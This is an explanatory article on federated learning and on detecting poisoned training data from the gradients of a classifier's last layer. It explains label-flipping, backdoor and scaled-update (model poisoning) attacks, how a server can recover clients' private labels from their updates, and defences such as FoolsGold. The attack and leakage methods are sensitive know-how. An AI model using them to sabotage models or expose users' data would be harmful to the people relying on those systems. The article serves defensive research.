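# Detecting poisoned training data from the gradients of a classifier's last layer

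## Federated learning and the poisoning attacks a server must detect

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered or mislabelled examples to a machine-learning model's training set, and the trained model then makes the mistakes the attacker wanted. A company that holds all its training data in one place can at least search it for bad examples. In federated learning, many parties, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together while each keeps its data private. The server that coordinates them receives only the changes each party proposes to the model, so it can't search the data.

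Those changes still reveal something about the data behind them. This is easiest to see in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, because its last layer has one row of weights and one bias (an added constant) for each class. Training on pictures of cats labelled "dog" changes the rows for cat and dog differently than correct labels would. Several defences check the last layer for such changes, but their designers disagree about what a poisoned change looks like.

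### One round of training

A neural network computes its predictions from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew, so a small step in the opposite direction makes the loss fall. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, repeats such steps many times over. The computer draws a small batch of examples, averages their gradients into a vector $g$, and moves the parameters from $w$ to

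$$w - \eta g$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The labels enter the loss, so a wrong label changes $g$.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning as a way to train on photos and typed messages without collecting them. Google's keyboard Gboard and Apple's assistant Siri both use it, according to a survey by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*. One round goes as follows:

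1. The server picks some of the participants, or clients, and sends them the current model $w_t$.
2. Each client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at a slightly different model $w^k$.
3. The client sends back its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w^k - w_t$.
4. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

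Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold, so a client with a tenth of the data gets a tenth of the weight. In the simplest version, each client takes a single gradient step. Its update is then exactly $-\eta g$, and the server can recover the gradient by dividing by $-\eta$. More often, clients take many steps before they report, to reduce communication. Dividing by $-\eta$ then gives the sum of the gradients from those steps, each computed at a slightly different model.

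The server receives an update and a claimed number of examples from each client, and cannot check either against the data. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), who propose a defence called FLAME, point out that a malicious client can claim a large dataset to give its update more weight. This is one reason they weight all clients equally, as several earlier teams did.

### Secure aggregation

Some systems hide even the individual updates from the server, because an update can reveal the user's data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which certain parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who reads that user's update can list the words.

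Their remedy, secure aggregation, uses random masks that cancel. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients have the updates 3 and 5 and share the mask 40. They send 43 and −35, which mean nothing separately, and the server gets the correct total of 8. (The real protocol works with remainders after division by a fixed number, so that a masked value looks uniformly random, and it has further machinery for phones that drop out halfway.)

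Secure aggregation rules out every server-side method discussed in the following sections, because all of them need to inspect each client's update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) noted early that it makes poisoning easier, since the server can neither spot an odd update nor trace it to a sender. This conflict between detection and privacy is hard to avoid, because a defender and a snooping server can both use a last-layer gradient to infer which labels a client trained on. *DisAgg* (2026), which presents a faster protocol, still calls the protection of individual contributions a central design requirement for practical systems.

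Two methods partly solve this problem, but both need more than the ordinary protocol, which gives the server only one sum. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts clients into random one-time subgroups and reveals only each subgroup's total, so that the server can look for a suspicious subgroup. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that runs inside a secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic procedure that computes a result without showing anyone the inputs.

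### Two attackers and ten honest clients

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, show that very few malicious clients can be enough to poison a model when the server only averages the clients' updates. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held all the images of one digit. In each of 3,000 rounds, every client computed one gradient step on 50 of its images. They then repeated the training with one or two extra clients who held images of 1s labeled as 7s.

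| | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy on 1s | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of 1s read as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |

Two of the twelve clients were attackers, but only one honest client had any 1s, so the attackers outnumbered honest clients two to one in training the model to recognize that digit. The other nine honest clients could do little to counter them. The model still classified the other digits almost as well as before.

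The example is clear but in some ways too simple. The model was a single layer, with ten rows of 784 weights, so the last layer was the whole model and the poison could not affect any other layer. MNIST is also an easy dataset because its classes are compact and far apart. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data affect federated training, warns that MNIST can overstate how well a method will do on harder images.

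### The attacks

The two attackers used label flipping, which means relabelling examples of a source class (here 1) as a target class (here 7). It requires no knowledge of the model and no tampering with the training software. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) tests the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50 clients who all held a similar mix. When one client in ten relabelled its dogs as cats, the share of dogs that the model recognised fell by about 8 percentage points. When four in ten did so, that share fell to zero, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The attack needed far more attackers than in the MNIST example, presumably because every honest client here had correctly labelled dogs, which counteracted the flipped labels.

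The attackers in Fung and colleagues' study were also sybils, which are several clients controlled by one person. If joining is easy and each client has equal weight in the average, an attacker can gain influence by opening more accounts.

A backdoor is a narrower kind of sabotage, in which the model behaves normally except on inputs that the attacker has chosen. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first backdoor poisoning attack to BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues, who pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch, called the trigger, to that class. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an unedited image can also contain a trigger. For example, a model can learn to label every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

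*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) went further with edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs that a model would normally classify correctly. Formally, each targeted input has a probability of at most $p$ under the natural data distribution, for some small $p > 0$. One example is a set of photographs of Southwest Airlines planes with the label "truck". Few honest clients have such pictures, so hardly any honest update counteracts the false label. An ordinary test set is also unlikely to contain such pictures.

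All these attacks can work through the data alone, but a client can also tamper with the update itself, which researchers call model poisoning. The best-known form is the scaled update. Suppose training has nearly converged, so that honest updates are close to zero. An attacker with $n_i$ of the $n$ examples trains a backdoored model, takes its update $\Delta_i$, and sends $\frac{n}{n_i}\Delta_i$ instead. The averaging step multiplies this by $\frac{n_i}{n}$, which cancels the scaling, so the new shared model is approximately the attacker's own. With ten clients that hold equal numbers of examples, the multiplier is ten. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious participants to reach 50% success with this method, compared with 400 who only poisoned their data. Scaling makes the update unusually long, so a server can detect it by measuring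 its length or reduce its effect by shortening it.

An attacker also chooses how much of its training data to poison. FLAME (Nguyen et al.) defines the poisoned data rate as the share of a client's training examples that are poisoned. The rate was 100% for the MNIST attackers, who held only relabelled 1s. A lower rate, with some honest examples mixed in, makes the client's update look more ordinary but also weakens the attack. The poisoned data rate is easy to confuse with the share of clients that are malicious, and results are hard to interpret unless both are reported.

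### How far honest clients differ

Detection would be much easier if the data were IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each client's examples are a random draw from the same pool, because all honest clients would then look alike. But McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as a defining property of federated learning, because the data on one person's phone does not represent the population.

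Experimenters usually have to create such differences artificially. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, describe the now common method of drawing a random mix of classes for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. A single parameter, $\alpha$, controls how much the clients differ. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every client gets the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class, as in the MNIST example. These differences reduce accuracy even without an attacker. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed setting, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

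Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always on the same scale. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by each class's overall share, which is 0.1 when there are ten equal classes. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which treats $\alpha = 0.5$ as severe, gives every class the full $\alpha$. With ten equal classes, its $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to $\alpha = 5$ in Hsu and colleagues' formula.

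Poisoning is hard to detect because honest clients can send updates that look malicious. A client whose data contains only 7s sends an update that pushes the model strongly towards predicting 7, and the updates from two such clients resemble each other about as much as those from two sybils.

### Robust averaging and the measures of success

The oldest defences ignore label information and replace the average with an aggregate that is harder to shift. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) showed why this is needed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, where they proved that a single malicious participant can force any weighted average to any value. Their rule, Krum, assumes at most $f$ malicious clients among $n$ and keeps only the update with the smallest summed squared distance to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the coordinate-wise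 median, which takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. Both rules are baselines for the newer defences discussed below. Krum's guarantee assumes that honest updates are IID. Its popular variant Multi-Krum, which averages several updates with the smallest summed distances, had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

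Researchers judge a defence by two measures of the final model and two of the clients. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs to which the model gives the attacker's label, and it was 96.2% in the two-sybil case. This rate has to be compared with the model's error rate when there is no attack. Tolpegin and colleagues' model misclassified 200 of the 1,000 dogs in the test set as cats with no attacker present, so a 20% success rate there would not show that an attack had worked. Main accuracy is the model's accuracy on clean test data. It matters because a defence can always stop an attack by ruining the model.

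The true positive rate is the share of malicious clients that the defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. False positives can be harmful. In the MNIST example, excluding one honest client removes a whole digit from the training data. The FLAME paper, however, computes its "true positive rate" as the share of flagged clients that are malicious, which is usually called precision. A defence that flagged one of 40 attackers and no honest clients would score 100% by that formula and 2.5% by the usual one.

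Researchers disagree about how to detect poisoning from last-layer gradients. Fung and colleagues based their defence, FoolsGold, on the idea that attackers with a common goal send updates that resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. Tolpegin and colleagues look for updates that differ from those of an honest majority. Others argue that the last layer alone is not enough. NIST's account of latent backdoors, which attackers design to survive retraining of a model's last few layers on clean data, gives that view some initial support.

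## What the last layer's gradient records about the training labels

All defences that inspect the last layer rely on the same equation. For each class, the gradient of the bias is the model's predicted probability minus the label, and the gradient of the weights is that difference multiplied by the model's internal representation of the input. A server that can estimate the predictions can therefore infer the labels.

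### From a label to a gradient

The earlier layers of a classifier turn each input into a list of numbers, its features $h$. The last layer then gives each class $k$ a score, or logit, from that class's row of weights $W_k$ and its bias $b_k$:

$$z_k = W_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

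The label is a vector $y$ with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class $c$:

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To get the gradient, differentiate $L$ with respect to one score $z_k$. The first term gives $-1$ if $k$ is the labelled class and 0 if it isn't, which is just $-y_k$. The second term gives $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$. The derivative is therefore $p_k - y_k$. A small increase in the bias $b_k$ raises the score by the same amount, and a small increase in one of the weights raises it by that amount times the matching feature. So the gradient for class $k$ is

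$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p_k - y_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k} = (p_k - y_k)\,h$$

*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) used these equations to extract private labels from gradients. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) derived them again to explain how a server could detect poisoning.

Every predicted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the bias gradient is negative for the labelled class and positive for every other class. The probabilities and the one-hot label each sum to one, so the gradient's entries sum to zero, and the negative entry equals the sum of the positive entries in magnitude.

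The weight rows follow the same signs only where the features are positive. Many networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, just before the last layer. The labelled class's row then contains no positive numbers, and the other rows contain no negative ones. Other functions, such as tanh, also produce negative features, and each negative feature reverses the signs of its entries in the weight rows. Even then, the labelled class's row points in the opposite direction to every other row, because all the rows are multiples of the same $h$. Zhao and colleagues use this as their general rule for finding the label.

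The gradient is negative for the bias of the labelled class and positive for the other biases. A client's update has the opposite signs, so it raises the bias of the labelled class and lowers the others.

### One example with two labels

Suppose a three-class classifier computes the features $h = (1, 2)$ and the probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ for an input. The true class is class 1, but an attacker relabels the example as class 2.

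| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled class 1** | | | |
| Bias entry | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight row | (−0.3, −0.6) | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Sum of weight row | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Relabelled class 2** | | | |
| Bias entry | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight row | (0.7, 1.4) | (−0.8, −1.6) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Sum of weight row | 2.1 | −2.4 | 0.3 |

The new label raises the bias entry of the source class by exactly 1, lowers that of the target class by exactly 1, and doesn't change that of class 3. These changes are the same for any prediction, because the label enters the gradient only through $-y_k$. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer therefore expect label flipping to show more in the rows of the source and target classes than in the early layers, which mostly extract features that all classes share.

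The sums of the weight rows come from *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a defence against backdoors. Its by-class gradient sum reduces the last-layer gradient to two numbers per class, the bias entry and the sum of the weight row. For example, the classifier for ten kinds of sketch in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) has 12,810 parameters in its last layer, and its by-class gradient sum would have 20 numbers.

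In the example, the cosine similarity between the two sets of weight sums is

$$\frac{(-0.9)(2.1) + (0.6)(-2.4) + (0.3)(0.3)}{\sqrt{1.26}\,\sqrt{10.26}} \approx -0.90$$

If two clients had this same input with different labels, they would send nearly opposite gradients. One of FedGrad's filters compares clients by the cosine similarity of such gradients.

The reduction discards the direction of $h$. For a single example, the sum of row $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)$ times the sum of all the features, so the features $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ would give the same sums for the same prediction and label. A backdoor trigger may activate unusual features, and the sums would not show which ones, although the full weight rows would. Features of mixed sign can also cancel. With $h = (3, -3)$, every weight sum would be zero, whatever the label. Transformers often normalise their features to an average close to zero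 just before the last layer, so their weight sums could be very small, and most of the signal would have to come from the bias entries.

Equation 9 in FedGrad's published proof wrongly gives the bias gradient as zero for every class $r$ other than the labelled one. The correct value is $p_r$ (multiplied by $1/\ln 10$ in the paper, which uses base-10 logarithms; this scales the gradient without changing its direction). A bias acts like a weight on a feature that always equals 1, so its gradient must follow the paper's equation for the weights, which contains $p_r$. Zeros would also break the rule that the gradient's entries add up to zero. After the equation, FedGrad correctly states that the other biases move in the opposite direction from the labelled class's bias. The error doesn't affect the defence, which computes the gradient from the clients' updates rather than from equation 9.

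### A whole batch

Averaged over a batch, the bias gradient takes a simple form:

$$g_{b,k} = \bar p_k - f_k$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the average probability the model gives class $k$ over the batch, and $f_k$ is the share of the batch with label $k$. In *GDBR*, Zhang and Chow (2024) rearrange this equation to count the labels. In a batch of $B$ examples, the number with label $k$ is $B(\bar p_k - g_{b,k})$. The server can't run the model on the client's data, so it has to estimate $\bar p_k$, which it can do by running the model on similar data of its own.

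By this equation, the bias gradients of an untrained model can't separate flipped labels from labels that are merely unusual. For example, an honest client might hold only 7s from MNIST, while an attacker holds only 1s labelled as 7s. An untrained model gives each of the ten digits a probability of roughly 0.1, whatever the picture, so both clients send bias gradients of about −0.9 for class 7 and 0.1 for every other class. Their weight gradients might differ, because a 1 and a 7 can produce different features.

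Once the model recognises digits, it assigns real 7s a high probability of being 7s, so the honest client's bias gradient is close to zero. It still classifies the attacker's images, which are labelled 7, as 1s, so the attacker's bias gradient is nearly +1 for class 1 and nearly −1 for class 7. If the attack succeeds and the shared model learns to classify 1s as 7s, its predictions match the false labels and the attacker's gradient shrinks too.

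Clean examples in a batch dilute the signal from poisoned ones. Suppose a client holds ten copies of the three-class example above and flips some of the labels from class 1 to class 2. The cosine similarity between its bias gradient and the clean one is 0.98 with one label flipped, 0.76 with two, −0.19 with three and −0.79 with five. Flipping a share $q$ of a batch raises the source class's entry in the bias gradient by $q$ and lowers the target's by $q$. In some of their backdoor tests on MNIST, Nguyen, Wong and colleagues poisoned only 5 examples in every 64, so the target's entry shifted by at most 0.08.

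Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer note that a backdoor attacker also trains on clean examples of the source class with their correct labels. Those examples move the source row in the right direction while the triggered ones move it in the wrong direction, so the two partly cancel, which also makes backdoors harder to see. In ordinary label flipping, the attacker relabels all of its source-class examples, so nothing in its own data offsets their effect.

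The sign rule is also weaker for a batch. A class's bias entry can be negative only if some example has that label, but a class that is present can have a positive entry. In an example from Perifanis and Pavlidis, a client held five sketches, one each of a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. The triangle was drawn as a single diagonal stroke, and the model assigned it a high probability of being a line. This pushed the total probability of "line" over the five sketches slightly above one, so the entry for "line" was +0.0049 even though one of the sketches was labeled "line".

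### What blurs the pattern

These equations describe one plain gradient step. Several steps, momentum or the popular optimiser Adam all blur the pattern.

After $T$ plain steps, the bias entry that the server recovers for class $k$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\bar p_{k,t} - f_{k,t}\right)$$

The server has the models from the start and end of local training, but not the intermediate models that produced the other predictions. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) identifies these unobserved models as one reason why private data are harder to recover from ordinary federated updates than from single gradients. The predictions also shift towards the client's labels during training. If a client holds only class 1 and a three-class model starts by giving each class a probability of $\tfrac13$, the first step contributes $\tfrac13 - 1 \approx -0.67$ to the entry for class 1. By the time the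 local model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9, a step contributes only −0.1. The sign stays the same for this client, but if a client holds several classes, an entry can be negative in one step and positive in the next, and the two partly cancel.

Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, measured how much a server can still read. Their method, RLU, rewrites the batch equation in terms of the model's mistakes. Let $S_{n,j}$ be the average probability that the model gives to class $j$ on examples labelled $n$, and let $N_j$ be the number of examples labelled $j$ in a batch of $B$. After one step, the expected change in the bias of class $j$ is

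$$\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(N_j \sum_{n \neq j} S_{j,n} - \sum_{n \neq j} N_n S_{n,j}\Big)$$

Examples labelled $j$ raise the bias for class $j$, and all the others lower it. The server estimates every $S_{n,j}$ from a small labelled dataset of its own and searches for the label counts that best fit the update it received. If the client trains for longer, the server simulates how the client's predictions probably changed over that time.

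With an untrained network on CIFAR-10, RLU recovered every label after one local epoch and 94.6% of them after ten. The share recovered by an older method, iLRG, fell from 97.9% to 71.7%. So the extra training did hide some information, but a server that modelled that training could still recover most of the labels.

Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients, so the first gradients in a round count more than the last ones. With momentum $\gamma$ and $m$ steps, the gradient of step $\tau$ gets the weight

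$$\frac{1 - \gamma^{\,m+1-\tau}}{1 - \gamma}$$

If the momentum $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the client takes ten steps, the first gradient has a weight of 6.5 and the last a weight of 1. When Chen and Vikalo raised momentum from 0.1 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10, iLRG's accuracy dropped from 91.9% to 45.0%. The accuracy of RLU, which accounts for these weights, dropped only from 93.5% to 92.8%. But RLU requires the client's settings, and a malicious client can ignore the ones the server specified.

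Adam distorts the sizes more because it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. In its first step, every parameter with a clearly non-zero gradient moves by about the same distance. The bias gradient (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) from the example would produce moves of roughly $+\eta$, $-\eta$ and $-\eta$. Adam keeps the signs, but the moves no longer add up to zero.

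The gradient reveals less about the labels as the model becomes more accurate. During training, the $S_{n,j}$ approach zero and so does the gradient of every correctly labelled example, until small random differences obscure the label counts. All four methods that Chen and Vikalo tested got worse as the model improved. When the model reached 80% accuracy, RLU recovered 80% of the labels. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, likewise found that gradients from early rounds reveal the most about the training data.

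A detector can tolerate more of this blurring than a method that counts labels, because it only has to find differences between clients. Dividing by the wrong learning rate, for instance, changes the length of the estimated gradient but not its cosine similarity to other gradients. In practice, defences work with blurred gradients. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's image classifiers trained for three local epochs per round with a momentum of 0.9. In FedGrad's tests with triggers, honest clients trained for two epochs and attackers for two or ten. The "gradient" in the FedGrad paper is therefore a sum over many steps, and the number of steps could by itself make an attacker's update look different from an honest one.

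### What the server learns about honest clients

The attack that made this leak widely known was a fix for an earlier method, Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG). DLG starts from a random input and a random label and adjusts both until their gradient matches the one a client sent, but it often settled on the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues instead read the label from the signs of the weight rows, then searched only for the input. Over 1,000 runs on each of three datasets, their method found the right label every time, while DLG found it in 79.1% to 89.9% of runs. The test was easy because the networks were untrained and each example had a separate gradient.

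Later methods handle batches, though some can perform badly when their assumptions don't hold. LLG, for example, assumes that features are never negative. In Chen and Vikalo's test on photographs of house numbers, a version of LLG recovered 98.4% of the labels from a network with ReLU but only 6.3% from the same network with tanh. RLU recovered all the labels in both cases. On CIFAR-10, RLU's accuracy stayed at 93% or higher at every tested level of skew between clients' data.

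More recent results confirm that the leak is serious, but they depend on the setting:

- Perifanis and Pavlidis took the five most negative bias entries from their client with five sketches and got four of the five labels right. The rule missed the line and chose "sun" instead. Giving a little weight to the length of each weight row corrected the mistake, but only if that weight lay between about 0.0008 and 0.019. With more, the method wrongly chose "donut", because the model had mistaken the circle for one and so produced a long row for each.
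- *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that recovers one training example exactly, subtracts its gradient from the total and repeats. It infers each label from what remains of the bias gradient, and every recovered example had the right label on all eight datasets. It needs a single-step gradient and a network whose first layer is fully connected.
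- *Fed-Listing* (2026) estimates the mix of labels that a client holds from last-layer gradients collected over many rounds. It targets graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, and it needs a dataset similar to the clients' own.
- *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) shows that a server can learn the pattern without any of the equations. A standard classifier guessed each client's most common traffic sign from how its model had changed after five local epochs. The guesses were best for clients with few kinds of sign.

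Labels are much easier to recover from the last-layer gradient than inputs are. When Perifanis and Pavlidis tried to reconstruct the five sketches from it, they got a typical square and a typical triangle, which looked little like the client's odd drawings. Leaked labels may still be a problem for a hospital, where a label can be a diagnosis.

Averaging the clients' updates before they reach the server, as secure aggregation does, reduces the leak. In a second test by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the server recovered 87.5% of the labels from one client's update but only 75.0% from the average of five or ten clients' updates. Assuming that all classes were equally common would have scored 80.0%. They deliberately used sketches that were difficult for the model, which made the label counts hard to estimate, so easier data might leak more. Even so, when the server had the average of at least two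 clients' updates, it never assigned any examples to the two classes that no client held.

Clients can add random noise to their updates instead. In Wei and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, adding enough noise to prevent image reconstruction lowered the model's accuracy from 67.4% to 63.3%. A version that added less noise in later rounds reached 64.2%. That much noise would presumably also make the class rows harder for a detector to read.

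A cheaper idea is to encrypt only the last layer, where the labels are most visible. Zhang and Chow show that this isn't enough, because the other layers' gradients depend on the same errors. The gradient with respect to the features is $W^\top(p - y)$. A server that knows $W$ and can work out this gradient from an earlier layer can solve for $p - y$:

$$p - y = (W W^\top)^{-1} W \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

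The server also needs typical feature values, which it can estimate from 1,000 images of its own or, with a small loss of accuracy on harder datasets, from random noise. Across five image datasets, the attack scored 97% to 99% at identifying which classes were in a batch and 81% to 95% at recovering the exact counts. The conditions favoured the server, which could alter the network before training and sent out initial weights that suited the attack. The attack works mainly in the first round, because afterwards the server no longer knows the encrypted weights. But a client that encrypted only the last layer would hide the evidence a last-layer detector needs and could still reveal its labels in that first round.

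## Attackers with a shared goal send similar updates

FoolsGold, the defence by Fung and colleagues, treats a group of very similar updates as suspect, however large the group is. Honest clients usually hold different data, so their updates point in different directions, whereas an attacker's fake accounts (sybils) all push the model towards the same mistake. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and other majority-based rules fail once an attacker opens enough accounts, but under FoolsGold each extra account adds another near-copy that the server can detect.

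### Why a shared goal shows in the class rows

For a single example, row $k$ of the last layer's weight gradient is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$. Write $e = p - y$ for the list of errors, one per class. The cosine similarity between the weight gradients $G_a$ and $G_b$ of two examples then splits into two factors:

$$\cos(G_a, G_b) = \cos(e_a, e_b)\cdot\cos(h_a, h_b)$$

The first factor compares the model's errors and the second compares the features.

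Once the model recognises 1s, two sybils who relabel 1s as 7s both have an error close to +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 7, so the first factor is nearly 1. Their images differ but all show a 1, so the features are probably similar too. The two gradients therefore have the same signs in the same class rows, and their cosine similarity is high.

If one honest client has only 3s, another has only 5s, and an untrained model gives every digit a probability of 0.1, the first client's error is −0.9 for class 3 and 0.1 for every other class. The second client's error is −0.9 for class 5 and 0.1 for every other class. The cosine between these errors is −1/9, or about −0.11, so the similarity between the two gradients can't be above 0.11, whatever the images look like.

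An honest client with correctly labelled 1s differs even more from the sybils. Honest clients and label flippers pull the source and target rows in opposite directions, as Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues derive in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022).

The false alarms described earlier also follow from the formula. Honest clients with the same single class look like sybils, and an honest owner of 7s resembles attackers who relabel 1s as 7s. FoolsGold corrects for honest clients who resemble an attacker, but not for those who resemble each other.

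### FoolsGold step by step

The authors published a revised account in 2020, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*. In each round $T$, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client $i$ has sent so far, $H_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{i,t}$.
2. It weights the parameters by importance, which it judges from the size of the shared model's last-layer weights. Sybils could otherwise disguise themselves by changing parameters that hardly affect the predictions, such as those for the black background in MNIST.
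3. It computes the weighted cosine similarity $cs_{ij}$ between every two clients' sums and notes each client's highest value, $v_i = \max_j cs_{ij}$. One close match is enough to raise suspicion.
4. It "pardons" clients who merely resemble a more suspicious one. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $cs_{ij}$ by $v_i / v_j$.
5. It gives each client the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j cs_{ij}$ and divides all the weights by the largest, so that at least one client has a weight of 1.
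6. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with a logit function, then clips anything outside that range:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

7. It adds $\sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_{i,T}$ to the model. Claimed dataset sizes don't enter this sum.

In a deep network, the server compares only the last layer's updates. It uses cosine similarity instead of distance because a sybil can easily change an update's length but can't change its direction without weakening the attack.

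The sum in step 1 helps because random noise partly cancels over many rounds. Suppose each sybil's update consists of a shared part plus independent noise that is twice as long. Two such updates have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 in a single round. After 36 rounds, the shared part of the sum has grown 36-fold but the noise only about sixfold, so the similarity rises to about 0.9.

Pardoning protects an honest client who happens to resemble a sybil. Suppose the client's highest similarity is 0.5, with a sybil whose own highest similarity is 0.98. The server reduces the 0.5 to $0.5 \times 0.5/0.98 \approx 0.26$. It doesn't reduce the sybil's similarity to another sybil, because both have the same highest similarity.

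The logit step matters most against large groups. With a weight of 0.05 each, 990 sybils would have a total weight of 49.5, about five times that of ten honest clients. The table below shows what the last steps do when $\kappa = 1$ and the largest weight before rescaling is 0.9.

| Highest similarity after pardoning | First weight | After rescaling | Logit value | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
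| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.056 | −2.33 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.444 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | infinite | 1 |

In this example, the server ignores every client with a similarity above 0.66 and leaves every client below 0.44 untouched. A larger $\kappa$ narrows the range in between by raising the 0.44, but the 0.66 stays the same. (The appendix of the paper gives formulas for both limits that are correct only for $\kappa = 1$, the value used in the experiments.)

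### How well FoolsGold stopped sybils

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on MNIST, photographs of ten people's faces, records of network traffic and product reviews. There were as many honest clients as classes, from 10 to 50, and each honest client held all the examples of one class. The attackers were:

- one client acting alone
- five sybils with the same goal
- five groups of five sybils, each group with its own goal (on all the datasets except network traffic)
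- sybils who relabelled five kinds of malicious network traffic as normal
- 990 sybils against ten honest clients, on MNIST

FoolsGold stopped most of these attacks, including the one with 990 sybils, and kept the models accurate. It did worst against the single attacker. In the 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues also ran the five-sybil attack on MNIST for every pair of source and target digits, and the highest attack success rate was 2%.

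Majority-based rules did much worse. On MNIST, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging, all failed as the number of sybils rose from zero to nine. FoolsGold still worked with nine. Multi-Krum was given the exact number of sybils, but it removed honest clients because the sybils' updates lay closer together than the honest ones.

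These tests suited FoolsGold because their honest clients shared no classes, which made them about as different as clients can be. Most of the experiments also left out the summed history and the importance weighting, so the main results come from a simpler method that compares the last-layer updates of a single round. Its strong performance supports the basic idea but gives little evidence about the two missing steps.

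Those steps were tested separately. Five sybils who trained on one image at a time, with 80% of their data poisoned, succeeded when the server used only the current round and failed when it used the history. The importance weighting mattered when sybils added noise designed to make them look different. Removing pardoning didn't let the traffic attack through, but it caused more errors on the target class, a sign that the server had penalised honest clients. The attack by 990 sybils succeeded when the logit step was removed.

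FoolsGold fails against a single attacker because it detects attackers by how similar their updates are to each other. A lone attacker may also resemble an honest client. When one client relabelled marked digits of all kinds as 7s, the backdoor failed completely, but the model's accuracy fell below 80% because it often failed to recognise real 7s. Presumably FoolsGold treated the attacker and the honest client that held the 7s as sybils and suppressed both. In the traffic test with one attacker, it also wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding.

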